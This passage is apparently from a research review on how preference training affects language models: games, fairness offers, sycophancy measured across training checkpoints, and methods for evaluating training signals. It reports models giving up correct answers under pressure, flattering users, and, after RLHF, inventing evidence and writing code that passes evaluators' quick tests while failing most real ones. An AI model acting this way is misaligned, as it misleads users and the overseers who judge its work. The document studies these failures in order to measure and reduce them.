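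For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the game so far and read the probability it assigned to each possible move. They compared base and post-trained models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's moves won. Base models won 213 times and post-trained models 22 times. The result barely changed when the prompt described the player as selfish, emotional or concerned with fairness. When both models in a pair got the same prompt layout, base models still won about five to one.

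The ratio of nearly ten to one leaves out just over half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs of models in four families of games). Shapira and colleagues discarded these because a model gave too little probability to the permitted moves or because neither model predicted people well. With no exclusions, base models win 380 to 100, or nearly four to one. Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, so the wins aren't independent. The winning models also aren't especially good at predicting people. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B have a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The post-trained version's correlation is −0.27, which means it tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people went on to refuse.

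In simpler settings the result reversed. On 2,416 games that people played only once, post-trained models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14, or about 4.1 to 1. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involved no opponent, post-trained models won 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

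Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative accounts of behaviour, which describe how people ought to act, from descriptive ones, which describe how they do act. Raters approve of cooperative, fair and reasonable answers, so preference training makes those answers more likely. In a one-off choice people often behave roughly as the norm prescribes, so a model trained towards the norm predicts them well. Over repeated rounds of a game, people start to bluff, bear grudges and punish opponents who treated them badly, and the same model fails to predict this. Damage from post-training alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because a damaged model should also get worse at predicting one-off choices.

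The evidence supports part of this explanation. For the one-off games, Shapira and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). But the Nash equilibrium is the game-theoretic solution for players who care only about their own payoffs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, while most raters would presumably approve of cooperation. "Normative" can describe either the game-theoretic solution or the behaviour people approve of, and the data mainly show a move towards the game-theoretic solution. Shapira and colleagues infer the move towards fair or kind behaviour from how RLHF works, without having asked people which moves they approve of. They acknowledge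 that textbooks and websites discuss one-off games at length, so post-training may simply make a model more likely to give the textbook answer.

### Even splits that depend on the wording

Fairness does show up when models make the choice themselves. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a version of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money and keeps everything if B refuses. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made little difference. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little.

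Cook and colleagues used these offers to estimate how strongly each model avoids unequal outcomes, with a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. When A offers a share p of no more than half, A's satisfaction is

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

where 1 − p is the share A keeps, 1 − 2p is how much more A gets than B, and α is the weight A puts on that gap. An even split is always worth 0.5 and keeping everything is worth 1 − α, so A should split evenly if α is above 0.5 and keep everything if it is below. For Microsoft's Phi 4, α comes out at about 1.5, and for OLMo 2 at about 3.7. Cook and colleagues cite a review of experiments on people that puts the average weight on inequality between 0.4 and 0.5. By this measure most of the models are fairer than people, which makes their choices less human-like and perhaps more approved.

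The fairness of the models' offers depended heavily on how Cook and colleagues described the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount and gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same as before, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The two versions aren't quite comparable, because most people would see nothing unfair in a trader who refuses to give a discount. Cook and colleagues also note that people become less generous as the other party becomes more distant and anonymous. The models may have been following the norm for each setting, as people do. Without human answers to the same reworded prompts, we can't tell whether the models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

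For agents, a smaller change in the prompt, from advising a player to acting as one, may matter more. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised Player A, but offered about 44% when told to play as Player A in the same game. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly, while OLMo 2 and Phi 4 favoured roughly even splits in both roles. An agent dividing a shared bill might drive a hard bargain or a generous one depending on whether its instructions cast it as an adviser or as the person paying.

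Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback produced the even splits, but they tested no base models. The models' explanations for their offers suggest that the splits may instead come from training text about the ultimatum game, a similar but better-known game in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. For example, Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% referred to game theory and the kind of offer that people commonly accept, which is reasoning that belongs to the ultimatum game.

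Both this study and the games study would be consistent with the idea that a post-trained model tends to give the answer that looks right for the kind of question it recognises. That answer would be the equilibrium for a table of payoffs, an even split of a pot of money between two people, and no discount for a currency trade. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would require asking raters which answer they approve of in each setting and checking whether post-training moves the model towards it.

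### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues looked for a few known errors, while Binz and colleagues scored how well models fit everything people did. A model can acquire the certainty effect and still become a worse match for people overall if it loses their typical logical mistakes, uneven memory and variety of answers. The prompts also differed. Itzhak and colleagues mostly asked a single question with no examples, which puts base models at a disadvantage. A Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, so a base model can pick up the format and some of that person's habits.

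The age of the models probably matters too, because the effect of RLHF depends on the base model's starting probabilities. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose the full insurance plan 70% of the time, and the reward multiplies that plan's probability by 2.72 relative to the basic plan's. A base model that already matches people would move from 70% to 86% and fit them worse, while one that picks at random would move from 50% to 73% and fit them better. The same kind of training could therefore have made GPT-3 more human-like, since its base model often ignored the options, and made recent models less so, since their base versions start much closer to people.

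In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), Yuan, Lin and colleagues tested this idea on written answers. They trained two small chat models on answers people had posted online, in some runs giving more weight to answers that other people had voted for. The weighted models became better at predicting which answers people prefer but gave less probability to new human-written answers. The models also gave less probability to people's answers in 40 control runs that assigned the same weights at random, so the drop came from weighting answers unequally, regardless of the votes. Yuan and colleagues then trained the models with DPO. If they had first fitted a model closely to people's answers, DPO moved its text further from human writing in all four settings. Otherwise, DPO moved the text closer in three of the four, although the model still gave less probability to new human answers.

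A third difference is whether a model predicts a decision or makes one. Shapira et al. and Binz et al. measured prediction, while Cook et al. and Itzhak et al. measured choices. A model that always played the equilibrium might play well but predict human players poorly. That would be a defect in a simulated customer, but in an agent that helps someone negotiate, getting a good price matters more than bluffing as people do. Even the studies of choices used text answers, which can miss biases that an agent shows when it books or buys things, such as accepting a website's preselected option.

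Yuan and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that varies preference training and holds the rest constant, but it concerns written answers rather than decisions. The other comparisons are between base models and fully post-trained ones. By Shapira and colleagues' definition, the post-trained models in their pairs typically went through both SFT and preference training. Some of these models weren't trained from the base model they are paired with. For example, one pair matches version 0.1 of a Mistral base model with version 0.2 of the chat model. The base models may also show some effects of post-training, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team now mix assistant-style text into base training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) raises the possibility that fine-tuning only brings out biases acquired in pretraining. Separating these explanations requires checkpoints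 from each stage of training.

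## Testing whether preference training produced the bias

Sycophancy is the bias attributed to RLHF that researchers have tracked most closely across training stages. The usual explanation is that people like agreement, so an assistant trained on their ratings learns to agree. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is consistent with this. A short calculation shows how a slight preference for agreement among raters could become a strong tendency to agree in an assistant. Researchers test whether this happened by comparing checkpoints saved before and after preference training, and the results differ from model to model. Their evidence concerns chat models that answer in text and use no tools.

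### How a slight leaning could grow

Suppose a user says her last train leaves at 23:40, when it leaves at 23:10. One reply agrees with her and another corrects her. Of every 100 raters who compare the two, 55 prefer the reply that agrees.

Developers usually turn such judgements into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r(A) and r(B):

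P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give 50%. To give 55%, the agreeing reply's reward must be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Preference training then makes high-reward answers more likely. In the ideal case described earlier, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose the assistant started out equally likely to agree or correct, and β is 0.1. The reward gap of 0.20 then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises agreement from 50% to about 88%.

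The assistant becomes more one-sided than the raters because training pushes it towards high scores rather than towards matching their split in opinion. With β at 1, it would agree 55% of the time, as the raters do. As with the insurance plans, the starting point also matters. With β at 0.1, an assistant that agreed 10% of the time before training would end at 45%, but one that started at 1% would end at only 7%. In the ideal case, DPO gives the same result.

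In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version. Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when, among the answers the model would have given before preference training, those that agree with the belief have a higher average exp(r/β) than those that correct it. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. (Itai Shapira is not the Shapira of the study of strategic games.)

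This condition means that a reward model that favours correction on average can still produce a more agreeable assistant. Suppose the assistant agrees with the user half the time, in ten equally likely ways. Raters prefer nine of these answers to the correction by 55 to 45. The tenth also tells the user to ignore the station's signs, and raters prefer the correction to it by 95 to 5. The tenth answer's reward is 2.94 below the correction's, so the average reward for agreeing is 0.11 lower than for correcting. With a β of 10, which barely changes the model, agreement falls from 50% to 49.8%. With a β of 0.1, it rises to 87%, because training nearly eliminates the tenth answer and favours the other nine.

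All of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters, that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, and that training reaches its ideal end point. The train example also assumes that the two replies differ only in whether they agree, which is rarely true of real pairs. The calculation shows that a small leaning can grow, but it can't predict how sycophantic a particular assistant will be.

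### What raters and reward models favour

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants and looked for its source in comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. As Itai Shapira and colleagues describe the result, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

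However, agreement is often the right response, according to more recent work. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data), Chatbot Arena (votes from visitors to a public website) and Community Alignment (judgements from annotators in five countries). They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

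| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Split without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59 to 41 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59 to 41 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52 to 48 |

Excluding ties, a 55 to 45 split is within the range of real data. But part of the preference for agreement is warranted. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

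Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally reward flattery. The large margin in Chatbot Arena should still concern anyone who trains on public votes. Even warranted agreement could bias a reward model, because a model trained mostly on examples where the user is right may learn to reward agreement itself.

Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when raters write the prompts themselves, because they then share the user's misconceptions. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to test this.

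Itai Shapira and colleagues tested what public reward models had learned, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The replies that accepted the wrong answer had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the replies that corrected it scored higher on the rest.

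They then sampled several answers to each question from a model that had only been through instruction tuning, and kept the answer with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change, though selecting among answers leaves the model unchanged. They also report that a checkpoint trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart, which is more direct evidence but only one comparison.

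### Sycophancy at each stage of three open models

If preference training is the main cause, sycophancy should be low after SFT and rise sharply at the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checks this in SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have released a checkpoint for each stage. All three use DPO or a close variant at the preference stage, so the study tests direct methods and not RLHF with a separate reward model.

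The study uses three benchmarks, because a model that never gives up a correct sum may still flatter someone who has behaved badly:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then challenges the model's answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, from a simple objection to one with a citation. The score used here is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
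- The Perez benchmark, named after its first author, opens with a user who describes her background and beliefs. She then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model picks the position that fits her views, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice. Its prompts include open requests for advice and Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong. A second model checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Yang and colleagues average four such rates.

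| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final | Change at preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
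| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, scores rose by an average of only 0.3 points. Scores rose much more from the base model to SFT, by about 14 points on Perez and 31 on ELEPHANT.

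The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. It is the ratio of Tülu 3's Perez benchmark score before preference training (84.8) to its score afterward (92.0). But a model that ignored the user's views would score 50, not 0, and measured from 50, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later score. Preference training also supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained between the base model and the end of the preference stage, or over a third.

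The largest rise after SFT came in Olmo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, when its Perez score jumped by 11.7 points. The Olmo 3 team included some chat prompts without checkable answers, so judgements of quality may have influenced training at that stage too. We can't tell from the scores whether those judgements caused the jump.

In the SycEval results, the apparent effect of SFT on sycophancy depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. SFT seems to reduce sycophancy in all three models relative to the base model. But SmolLM3 also had a mid-training stage, extra training on selected text between the base model and SFT, and it scored 24.5% at the end of that stage. SFT more than doubled that rate.

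Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it didn't, which gave them a direction in the model's internal state. Adding this direction made replies more sycophantic, though only slightly in Olmo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but SFT had 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all from SFT.

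This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because it compares the average level of the data, which is the wrong quantity. Preference training teaches the model from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues report that preferred answers did activate the direction more than rejected ones in all three families.

Comparing these checkpoints also cannot show whether the bias originally came from preference training of an earlier model, because frontier models that had already been through preference training generated much of the SFT data. If raters made an older assistant sycophantic and developers then trained a new one to imitate its answers, the new assistant would be sycophantic after SFT. Comparing its checkpoints would seem to rule out preference training, even though that was the original source. The SFT data would still be the right place to start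 for a developer who wants to fix the new model.

### Moving further but changing less often

Most tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that this count depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. To separate the two, they give the model a multiple-choice question alone, then the same question preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. They read the probabilities of the option letters each time.

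The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one:

gap = ln(probability of own answer) − ln(probability of suggested answer)

The push is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the most likely answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

In this invented example, a base model and its post-trained version both answer a question correctly, and a user then suggests a wrong answer. The probabilities not shown belong to the two remaining options.

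| | Correct answer, before → after | Suggested answer, before → after | Gap, before → after | Push | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.51 → −0.25 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Post-trained model | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.15 | 4.55 → 1.67 | 2.88 | No |

The suggestion moved the post-trained model almost four times as far, but only the base model changed its answer. A test that counts changed answers would rate the post-trained model as less sycophantic. That model would also be harder to correct when the user is right, so a low rate of changed answers isn't necessarily good for users.

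Yao and colleagues ran this test on 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Post-training increased the preferred answer's lead over its closest rival by a factor of two to twenty, but hardly changed accuracy on most of the datasets. As in the invented example, when the suggestion came with the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models, even though the suggestions didn't shift their preferences any less.

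A professor's claim already moved every base model more than a claim from a stranger who is "almost always wrong", and a user who insisted moved it more than the professor did. Across ten such comparisons between sources, four datasets and five pairs of base and released models, the same source moved both models in the pair more in 196 of 200 cases. The ranking of sources therefore seems to come from pretraining.

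Some of the apparent deference is just a response to an option's letter being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, a claim by the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds beyond that effect, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Post-training raised this addition to between two and four units in Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 lineage. Even if base models already defer to users, a developer's post-training may have made the deference much stronger.

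The pattern was different when the model answered a question and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could do the task mostly kept their correct answers, while all the post-trained models built from them gave up correct answers more often. On the fifth of questions where the models were least firm, the released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers. On the fifth where they were firmest, they still abandoned between 6% and 52%.

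When the user named a wrong answer instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions. Olmo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. A model that gives up an answer it is sure of as readily as a guess, with no new evidence, is complying with the user rather than reconsidering. Qwen2.5 Instruct kept about three-quarters of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't always have this result.

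Across the checkpoints from base to released model, Tülu 3 was most likely to give up its answers after SFT, and preference training reduced this tendency. Its base model mostly kept its answers, so SFT was enough to start the tendency. Olmo 2's base model wasn't among the three that could do the task, so the test can't show at which stage its tendency began. Olmo 2 gave up its answers more often after the preference stage than after SFT, and more often still in the released version, so preference training had opposite effects in the two lineages.

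### Preference data that did make a model give way

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, offer the strongest evidence that preference training produced the bias. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. None of the objections named another answer. Olmo 3 7B changed 12.5% of its answers after SFT and 31.6% after preference training. For Tülu 3 8B, however, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

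To find the cause of the bias, Blank and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 from the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts and varied only which models wrote the answers. In about half of Olmo 3's original preference data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model changed 13.6% of its answers after an objection, and the smaller one changed 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that changed more than a third of its answers. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the resulting model changed 0.6%.

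The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of test questions from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer. But two other findings support the result. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. And when Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the same two Qwen models, its rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0% instead of falling.

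They also continued SFT on Olmo 3's preferred answers without the rejected ones. This raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as the one from preference training. The contrast with rejected answers therefore raised the rate further than imitating the preferred answers did.

This shows that preference training can cause sycophancy, but not in the way the train example describes. Preferred answers agreed with users about as often as rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. The data therefore mostly penalised agreement with false claims, yet the trained model gave in to users more often. Apparently the model acquired a tendency of the larger Qwen model from answers that didn't show it.

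No person chose between those answers, so the rise isn't evidence that raters like agreement. The rise is also hard to remove. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for it and found little effect. A developer who finds no flattery in the preference data and declares it safe could easily be wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from Yao and colleagues about suggestions that come with the question. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, a distracting argument and worked examples with wrong answers. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong by following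 it. Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after tuning. Gemma, Mistral and Olmo 2 showed similar increases, but Qwen2.5's count fell from about 5,580 before tuning to 3,680 after.

Four of these five families also appear in Yao and colleagues' study, where base models flipped more often than their tuned versions in single-message tests. The studies may disagree because they read the answers differently. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:" and compared only the letters offered as options. Gupta and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same prompts and compared the letters A to P. "A" and "I" are also common words at the start of a sentence, so a base model about to write prose could seem to choose one of them. If that made the model seem to get a question wrong without the cue, the question would drop out of the count. This would make a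 base model look resistant when it wasn't answering, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Chat format alone probably doesn't cause the bias. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both plain and chat format, and the format neither created nor removed the effects. But they excluded the Olmo 2 base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

Qwen's pretraining data may also explain its behaviour. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter that data and write some of it, so the "base" model had probably already learned from assistants. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this explanation. They also compared only base and fully tuned models, so they couldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

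The type of objection matters even more. Yang and colleagues' SycEval found that base models abandoned correct answers at rates of 59–78%, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept theirs. SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection contains no argument. SycEval also uses a second model to grade free-text replies. In Blank and colleagues' tests, an objection that named a wrong answer made Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint give way 97.5% of the time. After preference training the rate was 96.7%, but it had almost no room to rise. Comparing the same two checkpoints could therefore suggest that preference training more than doubled sycophancy or that it made no difference, depending on whether the user names an answer.

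The studies that test each training stage separately have results that agree more than their conclusions suggest. All three find that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way in conversation. Both studies of Olmo 3 find that it made that model more likely to give way, by 3.3 points on SycEval and 19.1 points in Blank and colleagues' test. A developer who knows only that a model went through preference training therefore can't tell whether the training made it more or less likely to give way.

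The stage-by-stage comparisons also cover only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the main results on preference training concern DPO and similar methods. A large commercial assistant trained for longer against a reward model could behave more like the calculation with a β of 0.1. The evidence is also limited to sycophancy. For example, Cook and colleagues found even splits of money in released models, and running the dictator game on each checkpoint could show at which training stage those splits appear.

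### A checklist for attributing a bias to a stage

1. Choose the measure before comparing checkpoints, and state what score an unbiased model would get. For sycophancy, test objections with and without a named alternative, and include cases in which the user is right.
2. Use checkpoints from a single lineage, and confirm that each stage really started from the checkpoint before it. Check whether the pretraining or mid-training data contained text written by assistants.
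3. Make sure the base model is doing the task. Report how often it gives a valid answer, try more than one prompt format, and leave it out if it can't answer.
4. Report the push as well as the share of changed answers, and compare checkpoints on questions where they were equally firm. Treat a measure as uninformative if a checkpoint is already close to 0% or 100%.
5. Give the change at each stage in percentage points, with its uncertainty. A ratio to the final score can hide a large change if the neutral score isn't zero.
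6. Retrain from the same SFT checkpoint with different preference data and everything else fixed. Add a control that imitates only the preferred answers. If the bias doesn't move when the preferences change, they probably didn't produce it.
7. Find out who wrote and judged the data at every stage. To blame human raters, show that people made the comparisons and that they favoured the bias. If preference-trained models wrote the SFT examples, the bias may have come from an earlier model's raters.
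8. Keep the deployed prompt constant. In tests of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points with no training at all.
9. Repeat the comparison with the agent's tools switched on. A model that gives up the 23:10 train in a quiz may keep it when the timetable is in front of it, or may give way and book the wrong ticket.

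## Changing the training signal and measuring what users gain

The most direct way to find out whether preference training leaves users better off is to train the same model on different signals, give the resulting assistants to users and measure how well the users do. Several studies come close to this, and their results depend heavily on who judged the answers during training and what those judges knew. Most test chat models that answer in text, and only one tests agents with tools.

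### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

The case for preference training starts with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid raters to compare its answers with those of GPT-3, its base model. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the later training improved the ratings. Raters who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

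This is good evidence that the training made answers more useful to read. A base model often fails to answer at all, and raters can easily see that. But the raters were judging replies to other people's prompts and had no stake in the answers. Their preference doesn't show whether the answers were right or whether they helped the customers who had asked.

### More approval without more correct answers

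Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained SFT models further with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

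For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. They chose this reward because the students tended to write only a few simple tests.

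| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

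The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

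Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with true correctness as the reward. The model was then correct more often, and it misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. The problem was therefore caused by the choice of reward, not by reinforcement learning itself.

This is some of the cleanest evidence on preference training because nothing else changed between the two versions. However, the models had only 7 billion parameters, the programming reward only imitated human judgement, and the study tested no agents. Still, someone who skims a coding agent's work before accepting it is in much the same position as these evaluators.

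### The cost of training for warmth

Besides a persuasive argument, a warm manner may also win approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training directly for warmth affects accuracy. GPT-4o was told to rewrite 3,667 assistant replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. The researchers then used SFT to train five chat models on the new replies. They used no preference training, so the experiment measures the harm warmth can do but not whether raters' approval produces warmth.

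On four sets of questions with checkable answers, warm models had error rates an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Warm models are therefore more likely than the originals to agree with a user who says she is feeling low and holds a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat.

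Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

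The study measured how much accuracy models lost when they were trained to be warm, but not how users benefited. A frightened user may gain something from a kind reply that trivia questions can't measure, and finding out requires trials with people. It may also be possible to make models warm without making them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

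### Asking for the rating after the consequences

Raters sometimes approve bad advice because they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences before they rate the advice.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and the shop has none. The assistant can admit this, and she buys nothing, or it can claim that one of the sets is 8K. Liang and colleagues score no purchase as 0, an unsuitable purchase as −1, and a suitable purchase as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If the false claim leaves the shopper 90% sure that she is getting the cheapest 8K set, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and probably rates the assistant highly, even though her actual score is −1.

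Both kinds of feedback estimate the same quantity:

value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, and U(s) is how well the user can expect to do in each. With immediate feedback, P(s) is what the user believes after the conversation, so the assistant can raise the value by misleading her. With hindsight feedback, P(s) comes from a separate model of the world without access to the conversation.

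That model doesn't have to be accurate to help. If it gives the television a 20% chance of being 8K, the false claim is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so honesty still scores higher. If it wrongly gives a 60% chance, the false claim is worth 0.2 and training will reward it, but making the claim more convincing won't increase the reward.

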